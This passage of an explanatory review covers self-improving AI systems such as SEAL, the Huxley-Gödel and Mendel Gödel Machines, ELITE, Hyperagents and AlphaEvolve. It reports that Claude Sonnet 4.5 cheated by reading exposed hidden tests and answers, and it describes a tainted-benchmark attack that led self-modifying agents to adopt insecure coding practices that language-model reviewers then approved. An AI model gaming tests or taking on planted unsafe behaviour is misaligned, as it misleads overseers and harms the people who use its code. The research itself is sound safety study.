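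SEAL learned from 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. It kept the settings that led to a correct answer and discarded any that required more than 375 training steps. The researchers then tested it on eight other puzzles, with five new self-edits for each:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 0% |
| Self-edits without reinforcement learning | 20% |
| SEAL | 72.5% |
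| Best human-made settings | 100% |

The 72.5% success rate represents 29 successes in 40 trials, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles. The untrained version had eight successes. The difference is too large to dismiss as luck, but the exact rate is very uncertain because the five trials for one puzzle are likely to succeed or fail together, and each puzzle accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

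The researchers also selected puzzles that this small model could solve with the best human-made settings, which is why the last row is 100%. That score isn't evidence that the human-made settings solve ARC in general, and SEAL's 72.5% is not comparable with ordinary ARC scores.

Those settings were the same for every puzzle, so SEAL may have succeeded by learning one good default. Zweiger and colleagues justify their small training set by saying that learning a fixed self-edit doesn't require much data. The experiment shows that the model can learn to avoid bad settings, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can judge which settings suit a particular puzzle.

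### What the model chose and what the designers chose

The model made different choices in the two experiments, and the researchers made most of the others:

| Choice | Passage experiment | Puzzle experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Texts or puzzles to learn from | Researchers | Researchers |
| Content of the training data | Model, from a human-written prompt | Model, from a fixed menu |
| Learning rate and number of passes | Researchers | Model |
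| Update method (LoRA) | Researchers | Researchers |
| When to update | Researchers | Researchers |
| Test questions and correct answers | Researchers, from SQuAD | Researchers, from ARC |
| Reward and rule for keeping self-edits | Researchers | Researchers |

Popular accounts tend to give the model a larger role. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes a model that "quizzes itself" and can select its own learning rate. In the passage experiment, however, the questions came from SQuAD, GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and the researchers set the learning rate. VentureBeat quotes a post on X claiming that MIT had built an AI that can "rewrite its own code to get smarter". That fairly describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, but SEAL does not rewrite its own code.

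The lasting changes to SEAL's weights come mainly from the outer loop, since the copies that the inner loop trains are temporary. The outer loop also makes the model better at writing self-edits, which is one part of the improvement procedure, but the rules for testing and selecting self-edits stay fixed. No person approves each self-edit, which matters for whether a ban on self-improvement without human approval would cover SEAL.

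Zweiger and colleagues mention that a teacher model could write the self-edits and a separate student model could train on them. The teacher would be rewarded for the student's improvement. Such a system could use almost the same software as SEAL, but the student would no longer write its own updates.

### The cost of learning by trial

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a reward that is quick to compute, such as a check that the final answer matches the correct one. SEAL has to train and test a separate copy of the model to score each self-edit, which takes about 30 to 45 seconds.

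At that rate, testing 250 self-edits once each takes between 2.1 and 3.1 hours. The researchers tested each one three times, for 750 trials per round. They report that a round took about six hours on two H100s, powerful processors for AI work, which works out to about 29 seconds per trial. At the same speed, one round with 10,000 passages instead of 50 would take 50 days on the same two processors.

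Once the model has learned to write good self-edits, it can write one for a new passage and train on it without comparing several, but it still has to update its weights. Pari told VentureBeat that updating weights while a model is in use would require new infrastructure, and that the team had not tested whether SEAL's skill transfers to entirely new subjects or model designs. Adam Zweiger, the other lead researcher, told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

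### Letting the model design its own self-edits

The prompt had such a large effect on SEAL that one might want the model to write the prompt too. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers. The model first wrote a template with a set of LoRA settings and an instruction for turning any passage into training data. It then applied the template to each passage.

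The experiment used SEAL's 50 training passages and 200 test passages. In each round, the model proposed five templates and completed each one three times per passage, which gave 750 self-edits. For each passage, Cheong and colleagues selected the two best templates, with the best completion of each, and trained the model to produce both.

In one version, the model had no record of earlier templates. In the other, it saw an archive's two best and two worst templates with their scores. Cheong and colleagues started this archive with four entries based on SEAL's results, including the human-written "rewrite" and "long list" prompts. For comparison, they also ran SEAL with two fixed prompts. Round 0 in this table shows the accuracy on the test passages before any training:

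| Round | Fixed: implications | Fixed: rewrite | Own template, no archive | Own template, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's best template reached 45.1%, well above the basic "implications" prompt but below the 50.3% that the human-written "rewrite" prompt achieved without any training. The template asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, much like a mixture of the two good examples in the archive. Without such examples, the model tended towards metaphors, paradoxes and conditional statements. One template suggested comparisons such as "Photosynthesis is like a factory producing energy", which are a poor way to memorise names and dates.

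The initial 4.4% came from a template with a learning rate so high that training badly damaged the model. Two similar failures then entered the archive as warnings, and later templates used lower rates. Each test used a single template for all 200 passages, so the large swings partly reflect which template the model happened to write. Cheong and colleagues report margins of error of about three points, which cover variation between passages but not between templates.

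The templates also quickly became less varied. The similarity among the five templates in a round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.81 to 0.98 with the archive and from 0.79 to about 0.92 without it. Cheong and colleagues blame the filtered imitation that SEAL had adopted for its stability, because a template that wins slightly more often soon dominates the training data. The archive made the problem worse because, after the first round, no new template was good enough or bad enough to replace any of the four examples shown to the model, so the model kept seeing the same ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem because weaker agents in its archive can also become parents.

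The score with the fixed "rewrite" prompt fell from 50.3% to 40.7%, whereas in SEAL's own experiment it rose from 49.4% to 55.6%. Cheong and colleagues had left the original passage out of the training data to measure the effect of the model's own text alone, and they suggest that including the passage may have kept SEAL's training stable. Their model's rewrites also became shorter each round, perhaps because a long paraphrase has more chances to get a fact wrong, and the shorter rewrites lost information. But they had also changed the model, the grader and the number of winners per passage, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

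A template can change the training data and settings, but a conventional training program still computes the new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), the model instead reasons about a change and writes code that alters its weights directly, without a training program or a stronger teacher model. It then compares the edited model with the original on the same problems with the same random seeds, so that chance affects both equally. The paper presents this test as a substitute for a proof, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did for changes to code.

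### Forgetting under repeated self-edits

SEAL's main tests measure how well a model learns from one update. A model that kept learning would need many updates in a row, and each one could damage what it had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights contribute to many answers, so a change that improves one answer can make others worse.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a sequence of eight passages. After each self-edit, they kept the new weights, even if the edit had made the model worse overall, and asked the questions for all the earlier passages again. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined, though the model did not collapse completely. This is unsurprising, since SEAL's reward does not measure whether the model retains older knowledge.

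*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to a sequence of SEAL-style self-edits, constraining updates so that forgetting stays within a set limit. The limit is the same for every edit, but the paper suggests that future versions adjust it to the importance of the task.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, put forgetting into the reward itself. Their method, SCoL, has the model choose where to make a change. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and SCoL's model names up to ten layers to receive LoRA add-ons. A frozen model with SEAL training writes the implications in advance, so every method in the comparison learns from the same text. The reward for a choice of layers is

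accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

where λ sets the importance of remembering. Suppose that λ is 1 and that one choice gives 70% on the new passage but costs 30 points on the earlier ones. Another gives 60% and costs 5 points. The rewards are 0.40 and 0.55, so SCoL prefers the second, while a reward like SEAL's, which counts only the new passage, would favour the first.

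In each round of training, the model works through 50 passages and tries ten choices of layers for each, for a total of 500 trial updates. SCoL keeps the best update for each passage, so the model that chooses layers for the next passage already includes the updates kept so far. At the end of the round, SCoL trains the original model to make better choices from the start. Wang and colleagues report that SCoL learned new passages better and forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. When they trained the model to imitate only its best choices, it soon repeated the same few lists of layers, a loss of variety that Cheong and colleagues also encountered. They therefore switched to a method that learns by comparing better and worse choices.

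Reducing forgetting may not be enough if the space for new knowledge is limited. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested a different method that confines all updates to a bounded space. The model learned four sets of 500 facts in sequence. After the fourth set, it retained 31% of its original recall of the first. Each update could use only about 0.825 times as much capacity as the one before. If that pattern continued, twelve updates would use up 1 − 0.825^12, or about 90%, of the total capacity.

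These numbers don't carry over directly to SEAL, which has no such bounded space. The four sets also came from the same generator and shared a template and vocabulary, and the projection to twelve updates is based on only four. Still, the experiment illustrates how a system can accept every update without an obvious failure while steadily using up its ability to learn.

Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, citing another recent paper. However, SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write self-edits, and still uses ordinary fine-tuning to put the new facts into the weights. Pari suggested that a future version of SEAL could combine the two ideas.

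### Learning without ready-made questions

SEAL can learn to write self-edits only from texts that come with questions and correct answers. SQuAD has these, but most documents don't. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its prompt.

The self-edit and the test could share the same mistake. If the model wrongly infers from the invented passage that the Harrow bridge opened in 1927, it may put that date in both the implications and the reference answer. The updated copy would then answer "1927" and receive a reward for the wrong answer.

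*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in agents that write both a new policy for their tasks and the tests for it. Its solution, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, is also abbreviated to SEAL but is unrelated to MIT's method. The agent may still use its own tests for debugging, but passing them is no longer enough for the new policy to be adopted. A fixed program outside the agent, rather than a person or a language model, compares the old and new policies on hidden cases and applies a rule against regressions. This protects the decision from the agent's mistakes, but someone still has to supply the hidden cases and a way to score them, and much the same requirement limits MIT's SEAL.

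Wang and colleagues avoid questions altogether in a second version of SCoL. It rewards an update for making the passage more probable to the model:

log p_after(passage) − log p_before(passage)

It then subtracts a penalty if earlier passages have become less probable. This reward can be computed from any text, but a model can learn to predict a passage's wording without being able to use its facts. In MIT's experiment, training on the passage alone aimed at this kind of prediction and barely raised accuracy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that their method did better than ordinary sequential fine-tuning when tested on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents. The model received the questions only after it had processed the whole text, and it had learned to choose layers on shorter texts than those in the test.

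## Hyperagents and other successors (2025 to 2026): making the improvement procedure editable

SEAL changes a model's weights, but most successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) kept their models frozen and changed the improvement procedure instead. The DGM had been limited by two fixed parts of that procedure, the formula for choosing parents and the human-written prompt that o1 used to suggest changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine replaced the formula in October 2025. Hyperagents, first released in March 2026, made the instructions for self-modification part of the program that the agents can edit.

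### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM gives high-scoring agents better odds of becoming parents, which makes sense only if agents that solve more tasks also produce better children. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) found that this link is weak. They proposed judging an agent by its clade, a word the biologist Julian Huxley used to mean a common ancestor and all its descendants.

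The new measure is called clade-metaproductivity, or CMP:

CMP(T, a) = E[ U(best agent in a's clade when the search ends) ]

Here T is the current archive, a is the agent the system may modify next, and U is the share of tasks an agent solves. E is the average over the ways the search might continue.

The true CMP depends on the future, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from tests it has already run. It adds up the results of the agent and all its descendants so far:

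estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A has passed 5 of its 10 tests, and its two children have passed 2 of 10 each. A's clade has 9 passes in 30 tests, or 30%. Agent B has passed 4 of 10, but its two children have passed 6 of 10 and 8 of 10, so its clade has 18 passes in 30 tests, or 60%. The DGM's formula favours A, which has the higher score and the same number of children, while HGM favours B because its clade has the higher pass rate.

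The estimate averages over the clade, while the definition concerns the clade's best agent. HGM narrows this gap by giving more tests to agents that do well, so their results count for more in the average. If B's best child took 30 more tests and passed 24, the estimate for B would rise to 42 out of 60, or 70%.

HGM chooses which agent to modify partly at random, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the pass rate of that agent's clade, and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has had few tests, so one of its agents sometimes gets the highest draw. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows all the distributions, and its choices follow the estimated pass rates more closely.

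HGM also separates testing from editing. The DGM gives every working child a whole batch of tasks, but HGM tests one agent on one task at a time. After N tests, it creates a new agent only if N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. HGM soon stops using its testing budget on an agent that fails its first few tasks.

### What better selection gained

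In the conference version of the paper, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's estimate with the best average score that any of its descendants reached. They excluded the branch with the best descendant from the estimate, because including it would have revealed the outcome being predicted. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM's estimate correlated with the outcome at 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the DGM's measure and 0.44 for SICA's. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's advantage is small on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44 for SICA) but large on Polyglot (0.87 against 0.36 for the DGM).

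The three systems then started from the same agent, with a limit of 800 tests each:

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Repeated errors after 360 tests | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM beats the DGM by about two tasks in 60 on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The time saving is much larger, but part of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel and starting a new job whenever a processor becomes free, rather than from CMP.

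A longer run with GPT-5 mini used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 tasks that had played no part in the search, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, the best human-designed agent with officially checked results. With the larger GPT-5, it solved 48.8%, while SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 48.3%.

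The paper's subtitle calls this "human-level coding agent development". The phrase refers to agents designed by people, not to human programmers. In the last comparison, the two agents differed by only one task and used different models. The gain of more than five points over the initial agent on unseen tasks is better evidence that the search found something useful.

### What the theorem about the Gödel machine assumes

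Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the exact CMP could imitate a Gödel machine. Such a system would compare the exact prospects of the parent and its child instead of proving that a change is worthwhile.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and the system earns no reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events.
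- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

Schmidhuber's original machine runs only once, receives reward along the way, and spends part of its lifetime on proofs, so the theorem covers a much easier problem. The theorem also requires the exact CMP, which HGM only estimates from a pass rate on past tests. HGM approximates a Gödel machine in that it estimates the right quantity, but it has no guarantee that any particular change will help.

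### Learning from comparisons between agents

HGM chooses parents differently from the DGM, but its agents still base each change on the record of a single failed task. One failure is poor evidence of what is wrong with an agent, since the cause may be peculiar to that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the agents more than one record to compare. The system is named after Gregor Mendel because he used controlled comparisons to isolate inherited traits.

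The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), released in August 2026, keeps HGM's method of choosing parents and has three ways of making a change:

- *Clonal mutation* uses one agent's record of one failed task, as before.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* gives an agent its own records from two tasks, at least one of them a failure, and asks it to find a recurring weakness or a telling contrast.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* compares two agents from different lines of descent on the same task.

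Suppose two agents try to fix the same bug. One edits the first matching file and fails, while the other finds every file that uses the function and succeeds. In a hybridization, the first agent studies both records and adds a similar search to its own scaffold, without copying the other agent's source files. The records come from tests the system has already run, so comparing them requires no extra testing. The MGM prefers to test agents on tasks that another agent has failed, which makes these comparisons possible more often.

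A simple model explains why this should help. An agent has L features, d of which are faulty, and a task succeeds only if none of the k features it needs is faulty. The chance of success is then ((L − d)/L)^k. With 100 features, 20 of them faulty, an agent passes a task that needs five features about 33% of the time.

A failed task shows only that at least one of those five features is faulty. If exactly one is, a random guess finds it one time in five. If the agent fails another task because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only two features, the fault must be one of those two, so a random guess finds it half the time.

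Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair in this model if the evidence is sound. If the two failures had different causes, the features they share might all be working, and the comparison would mislead the agent. The paper's simulations can't show how often this happens, because Liu and colleagues set the size of the advantage themselves.

On real tasks, the MGM raised the Polyglot score of a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%, above the listed score of GPT-5. This is a far larger gain than the DGM made on the same benchmark. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the MGM's scaffold reached 96.9%, but that figure is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have done well with a simple scaffold too.

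### Improvement without benchmark scores

The DGM, HGM and MGM all spend much of their budget on tests. Testing 80 agents on 60 tasks each, for example, takes 4,800 runs. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November 2026, Ren and colleagues removed these tests from the search. Their method, Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE), relies on the model's reading of the code and on fixed checks:

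1. The model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes several improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness in the current code.
2. It carries out each proposal separately, always starting from the same parent.
3. Scripts discard any version that doesn't run properly or that goes beyond the permitted changes.
4. The model reads the remaining versions and looks for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with one another. It then writes a compatible selection into a single new agent.

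A stricter set of scripts accepts or rejects this agent. The search never uses a score, so it combines parts of the versions in step 4 instead of picking one.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, ELITE raised the initial agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, both less than two tasks ahead, but ELITE took about a ninth of the DGM's time and a third of HGM's. Without further changes, ELITE's final agent also scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

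ELITE's search doesn't use a score, so an agent can't raise one dishonestly, which removes one route to objective hacking. But ELITE has no reliable way to detect a change that runs properly but makes the agent worse. It depends heavily on the frozen model's judgement of code, and would probably do worse with models from early 2025. The scripts also matter, since performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the first set of checks.

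### Hyperagents: the task and its improvement in one program

All these methods concern coding agents, which use the same skill to do their tasks and to change themselves. For most other work, these skills are different. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which teaches it nothing about editing its own program.

Meta Agent Search and the DGM had kept the instructions for proposing changes fixed. A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including its own instructions.

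The first hyperagent is simple, with a frozen model, a tool for shell commands and a tool for editing files. The task agent makes one call to the model and returns the answer. The meta agent's prompt is a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent also has access to earlier test results and the number of iterations left.

The outer loop comes from the DGM, except that the parent's own meta agent decides what to change. The formula for choosing parents also differs in one respect. In the DGM, an agent that solves half the tasks always gets a performance factor of 0.5. Here, an agent gets 0.5 when its score equals the average of the three best agents, so the standard rises as the archive improves. If that average is 0.62, an agent with a score of 0.50 gets a factor of only 0.23.

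Zhang and colleagues tested the system, which they call DGM-Hyperagents, on four kinds of task:

- programming exercises from Polyglot;
- predicting from the text of a research paper whether a leading machine-learning conference accepted it;
- writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot;
- grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

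In the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible. Rewarding height alone makes the robot stand up straight. Jumping takes it higher, but the reward must first encourage it to crouch.

### What five runs found

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians with 95% confidence intervals. Over 80 iterations on Polyglot, DGM-Hyperagents improved its score on the full benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231 to 0.280). The DGM had improved from 0.142 to 0.307 with the same models. The gains are similar, although DGM-Hyperagents started without the DGM's custom-made prompt for improving coding agents.

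A later discovery casts some doubt on both results. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that the published code of both systems left the hidden tests and correct answers for such exercises where an agent could reach them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this access to cheat in their trials, though the older models in the original experiments may not have. The Hyperagents team confirmed the fault and the proposed fix.

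For paper review and robot rewards, a single run of 100 iterations covered both subjects. This table gives scores on tasks that the agents had not seen during the search:

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
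| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review greatly overstates the improvement in judgement. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't return its answers in the required format. At one point in the search, an agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, which suggests that guessing would score about 0.5. An agent could therefore get most of the way to 0.710 just by fixing its output format and guessing. Comparing 0.710 with the human-made reviewer's 0.630 is more informative.

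The formatting problem also affects the comparison between methods. A median of 0.0 means at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that got nothing right, probably because its answers were still unreadable. For the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive, the paper review scores mostly reflect how hard it was to fix the formatting. The robot scores are a better measure of solution quality, and the full system also outperformed both versions on those.

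Zhang and colleagues report that the full system's lead over the original DGM and both reduced versions is statistically significant in both subjects (p < 0.05). The evidence is fairly thin because each method was run only five times. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose smallest possible exact two-sided p-value with five pairs is 0.0625, so getting p < 0.05 depends on a one-sided test or an approximation.

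The most demanding comparison is with the customised DGM, whose fixed prompt people had rewritten to suit the new subjects. DGM-Hyperagents had higher medians, 0.710 against 0.590 and 0.372 against 0.348, but neither difference is statistically significant. The experiment supports only the claim that an editable meta agent can do about as well as a procedure that people have adapted by hand. In the robot task, agents from DGM-Hyperagents almost always got the robot to jump, while those from the customised DGM often left it standing tall.

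### How the agents changed

In one logged run, an instruction at generation 39 told the model to be "rigorous and critical" when reviewing papers, but this proved unreliable. By generation 54, the meta agent had concluded that a fixed process worked better than instructions about attitude. Its new version listed a paper's weaknesses against a checklist, then applied set rules to reach a decision. For the robot, the most useful early change was a list of the variables that existed in the simulator, because the model had been inventing others and its code had failed to run.

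The meta agents also changed how they worked. Some began to read earlier test results before editing. Others added a record of scores over time, a memory for lessons and plans, or a rule to attempt large changes early and only safe repairs near the end. In one memory entry, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, generation 64 was more balanced, and the next version should combine them. Another entry included a warning that a later correction had gone too far, so that 94% of papers were now accepted.

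Zhang and colleagues emphasise that nobody asked for these features. Most are standard practice for anyone who runs a long series of experiments, so a model trained on a great deal of code could probably reproduce them. Still, the original DGM could not have added them to its improvement procedure.

### Measuring the ability to improve

A better task score doesn't by itself show that an agent has become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They hold a meta agent M fixed, give it a starting task agent A, and let it produce up to k new task agents:

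imp@k = score of the best new task agent − score of A

For example, if A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.35. The experimenters choose the best agent using one set of tasks and measure its score on another. Gains of the same size count equally, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than from 0.0 to 0.1.

They used mathematics grading for this test because the hyperagents had never worked on it. From each of the five runs on paper review and robot rewards, they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved quickly. They then froze its meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce a good grader. To find out which half of the program mattered, they also carried over the task agent or the meta agent alone:

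| Carried over from the earlier run | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

All ten runs with an experienced meta agent succeeded, while only one of the other ten came close. This is the paper's best evidence that a system can learn something general about improvement. By contrast, agents from the customised DGM had a median imp@50 of 0.0 when they moved to mathematics grading.

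But the starting point was very low. The initial grader again scored zero because of its output format, and the inexperienced meta agent had only a one-sentence prompt. A person could perhaps have closed much of the gap by adding a few lines about reading the test results and checking the answer format. The experiment shows that the system can write such guidance itself, and that the guidance is useful in a new subject.

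The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience produced graders that scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those without it. The difference isn't statistically significant. Experience gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it improved the final result.

In another run, an experienced meta agent began with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, and raised its accuracy from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test tasks. On the whole benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The average error size barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175.

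### What hyperagents can and cannot edit

According to an appendix to *Hyperagents*, a hyperagent can change the prompts, tools, memory, records, error handling and control logic of both its task agent and its meta agent. It can also change how often it calls the model and how it organises those calls.

A hyperagent cannot change the model, the task data, the program that scores the agents, or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent the agents from gaming the tests, and to make runs comparable. They also withheld the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent could still exploit weaknesses in the scores used during the search.

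*Hyperagents* makes one exception in a separate, preliminary experiment, where the system can alter its own rule for selecting parents. The paper reports early signs that the system could rediscover and adapt known search strategies, and it describes further steps in this direction as feasible. It is still unclear whether such a system can reliably find a better rule than a carefully designed one.

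Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the system that rewrote its scaffold for text-based games, divides the editable parts from the fixed ones differently. One frozen model works at three levels. It plays the games, rewrites the scaffold for playing them, and rewrites the strategy for changing that scaffold. This strategy includes the rules for choosing which versions to build on and which to keep, so the system can edit part of what DGM-Hyperagents normally leaves fixed. The code that runs the highest level stays frozen, and the model cannot edit the game scores.

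Both designs therefore have an editable improvement procedure inside a fixed outer layer. In both, people chose the goal and the system cannot rewrite the score. Zhang and colleagues hope that later systems will be able to change more of the outer layer, and eventually even their hardware. They caution that their experiments used frozen models and a limited set of tasks, and that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

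### Security flaws that later agents inherit

A system that builds on its own earlier versions can also inherit their faults. Ken Thompson described an extreme case in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, using a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. A tampered compiler could insert a hidden flaw into other programs and into each new version of itself, even when the new version's source code was clean.

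Roesner and Kohno asked whether a tainted benchmark could have a similar effect on a self-modifying coding agent. In their scenario, an attacker supplies the benchmark but cannot directly change the agent or its model. They let agents modify themselves for several generations using such a benchmark, then gave the resulting agents ordinary programming tasks that did not call for insecure code.

SICA and Hyperagents were both vulnerable to a tainted benchmark without substantial modification. In all five runs with that benchmark, three with SICA and two with Hyperagents, the final agent left out a standard security check in all 30 of its answers. The agents had written the unsafe practice into their own instructions and applied it far too widely. Agents that used a clean version of the benchmark wrote safe code every time.

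The DGM was harder to affect. Its fixed prompt, which had no security purpose, discourages changes aimed at particular tasks, and the original system never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite this prompt before they could continue, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do.

Even the altered DGM gave mixed results. With the model Qwen3.5-397B, all 60 answers from two runs were insecure. With gpt-oss-120b, one agent built an unsafe tool but never used it, and all its answers were safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built only tools that were safe by default, although the same model had adopted the unsafe practice in SICA and Hyperagents. Most of the other weaknesses the researchers tried at first were less successful, and they dropped several after early trials. A weakness they tried later appeared in 35 of 48 answers from Hyperagents and 15 of 48 from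 SICA.

The experiments are small, with one or two runs for each combination of system and model. Roesner and Kohno also leave open whether a few tainted tasks in a large, mostly sound benchmark would have the same effect.

Once an agent had acquired the weakness, further self-modification rarely removed it. The researchers took one affected agent from each system and let it continue with a different benchmark. They then counted the insecure answers out of 30:

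| Benchmark for further self-modification | Altered DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark with one related task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Benchmark designed against this weakness | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because code without the security check still passed its tests. Only a benchmark that penalised this particular weakness made much difference, and an operator would have to know about the weakness to design one. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA limited it to special cases, and the altered DGM kept its unsafe tool alongside a new, safe one.

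Automated review did not reliably prevent the problem either. SICA has three language-model reviewers that examine each proposed change, and they approved the unsafe ones. In one run, the agent described the practice as a security mistake and proposed limiting it, but the reviewers' only feedback was to simplify the instructions, and the practice remained. Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems. It approved the first unsafe change, partly because the agent would otherwise fail the tests. In the next generation, it required the agent to keep the security check, and all the agent's answers were safe.

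## AI-written changes to deployed systems and to model training (2025 to 2026)

In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, language-model reviewers approved unsafe changes to agents that nobody used for real work. AI developers now use AI-written code in data centres, chips and the programs that train new models, so a fault that reviewers miss can reach customers or later models.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early and well-documented case. It searches for better algorithms, and Google has used some of those it found to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

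### How AlphaEvolve proposes and tests code

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person defines what the program should achieve, and the system works out how to achieve it. The person supplies a starting program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting version can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number.

The person also writes an evaluation function, which gives each program one or more scores. If the task is to find large networks with a certain property, the function runs the program to produce a network, checks the property and returns the network's size. The search then repeats five steps:

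1. A script draws a parent program from a database, along with several other programs as sources of ideas.
2. It combines them into a prompt with their scores and any background from the user, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model writes its changes as pairs of text, each with an exact passage to find and a replacement.
4. The script applies the changes to produce a child program, and the evaluation function scores it.
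5. The database stores the child and its results for use in later prompts.

In the original version of AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash made proposals at a high rate, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, new programs take easy tests first, and only promising ones go on to harder tests. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time to test a single program. The database also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes methods that balance a program's score against differences in features such as length and complexity.

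FunSearch, Google DeepMind's previous system of this kind, changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of outputs. It still depends on a score that a computer can calculate, so it cannot be used for tasks that need experiments by hand.

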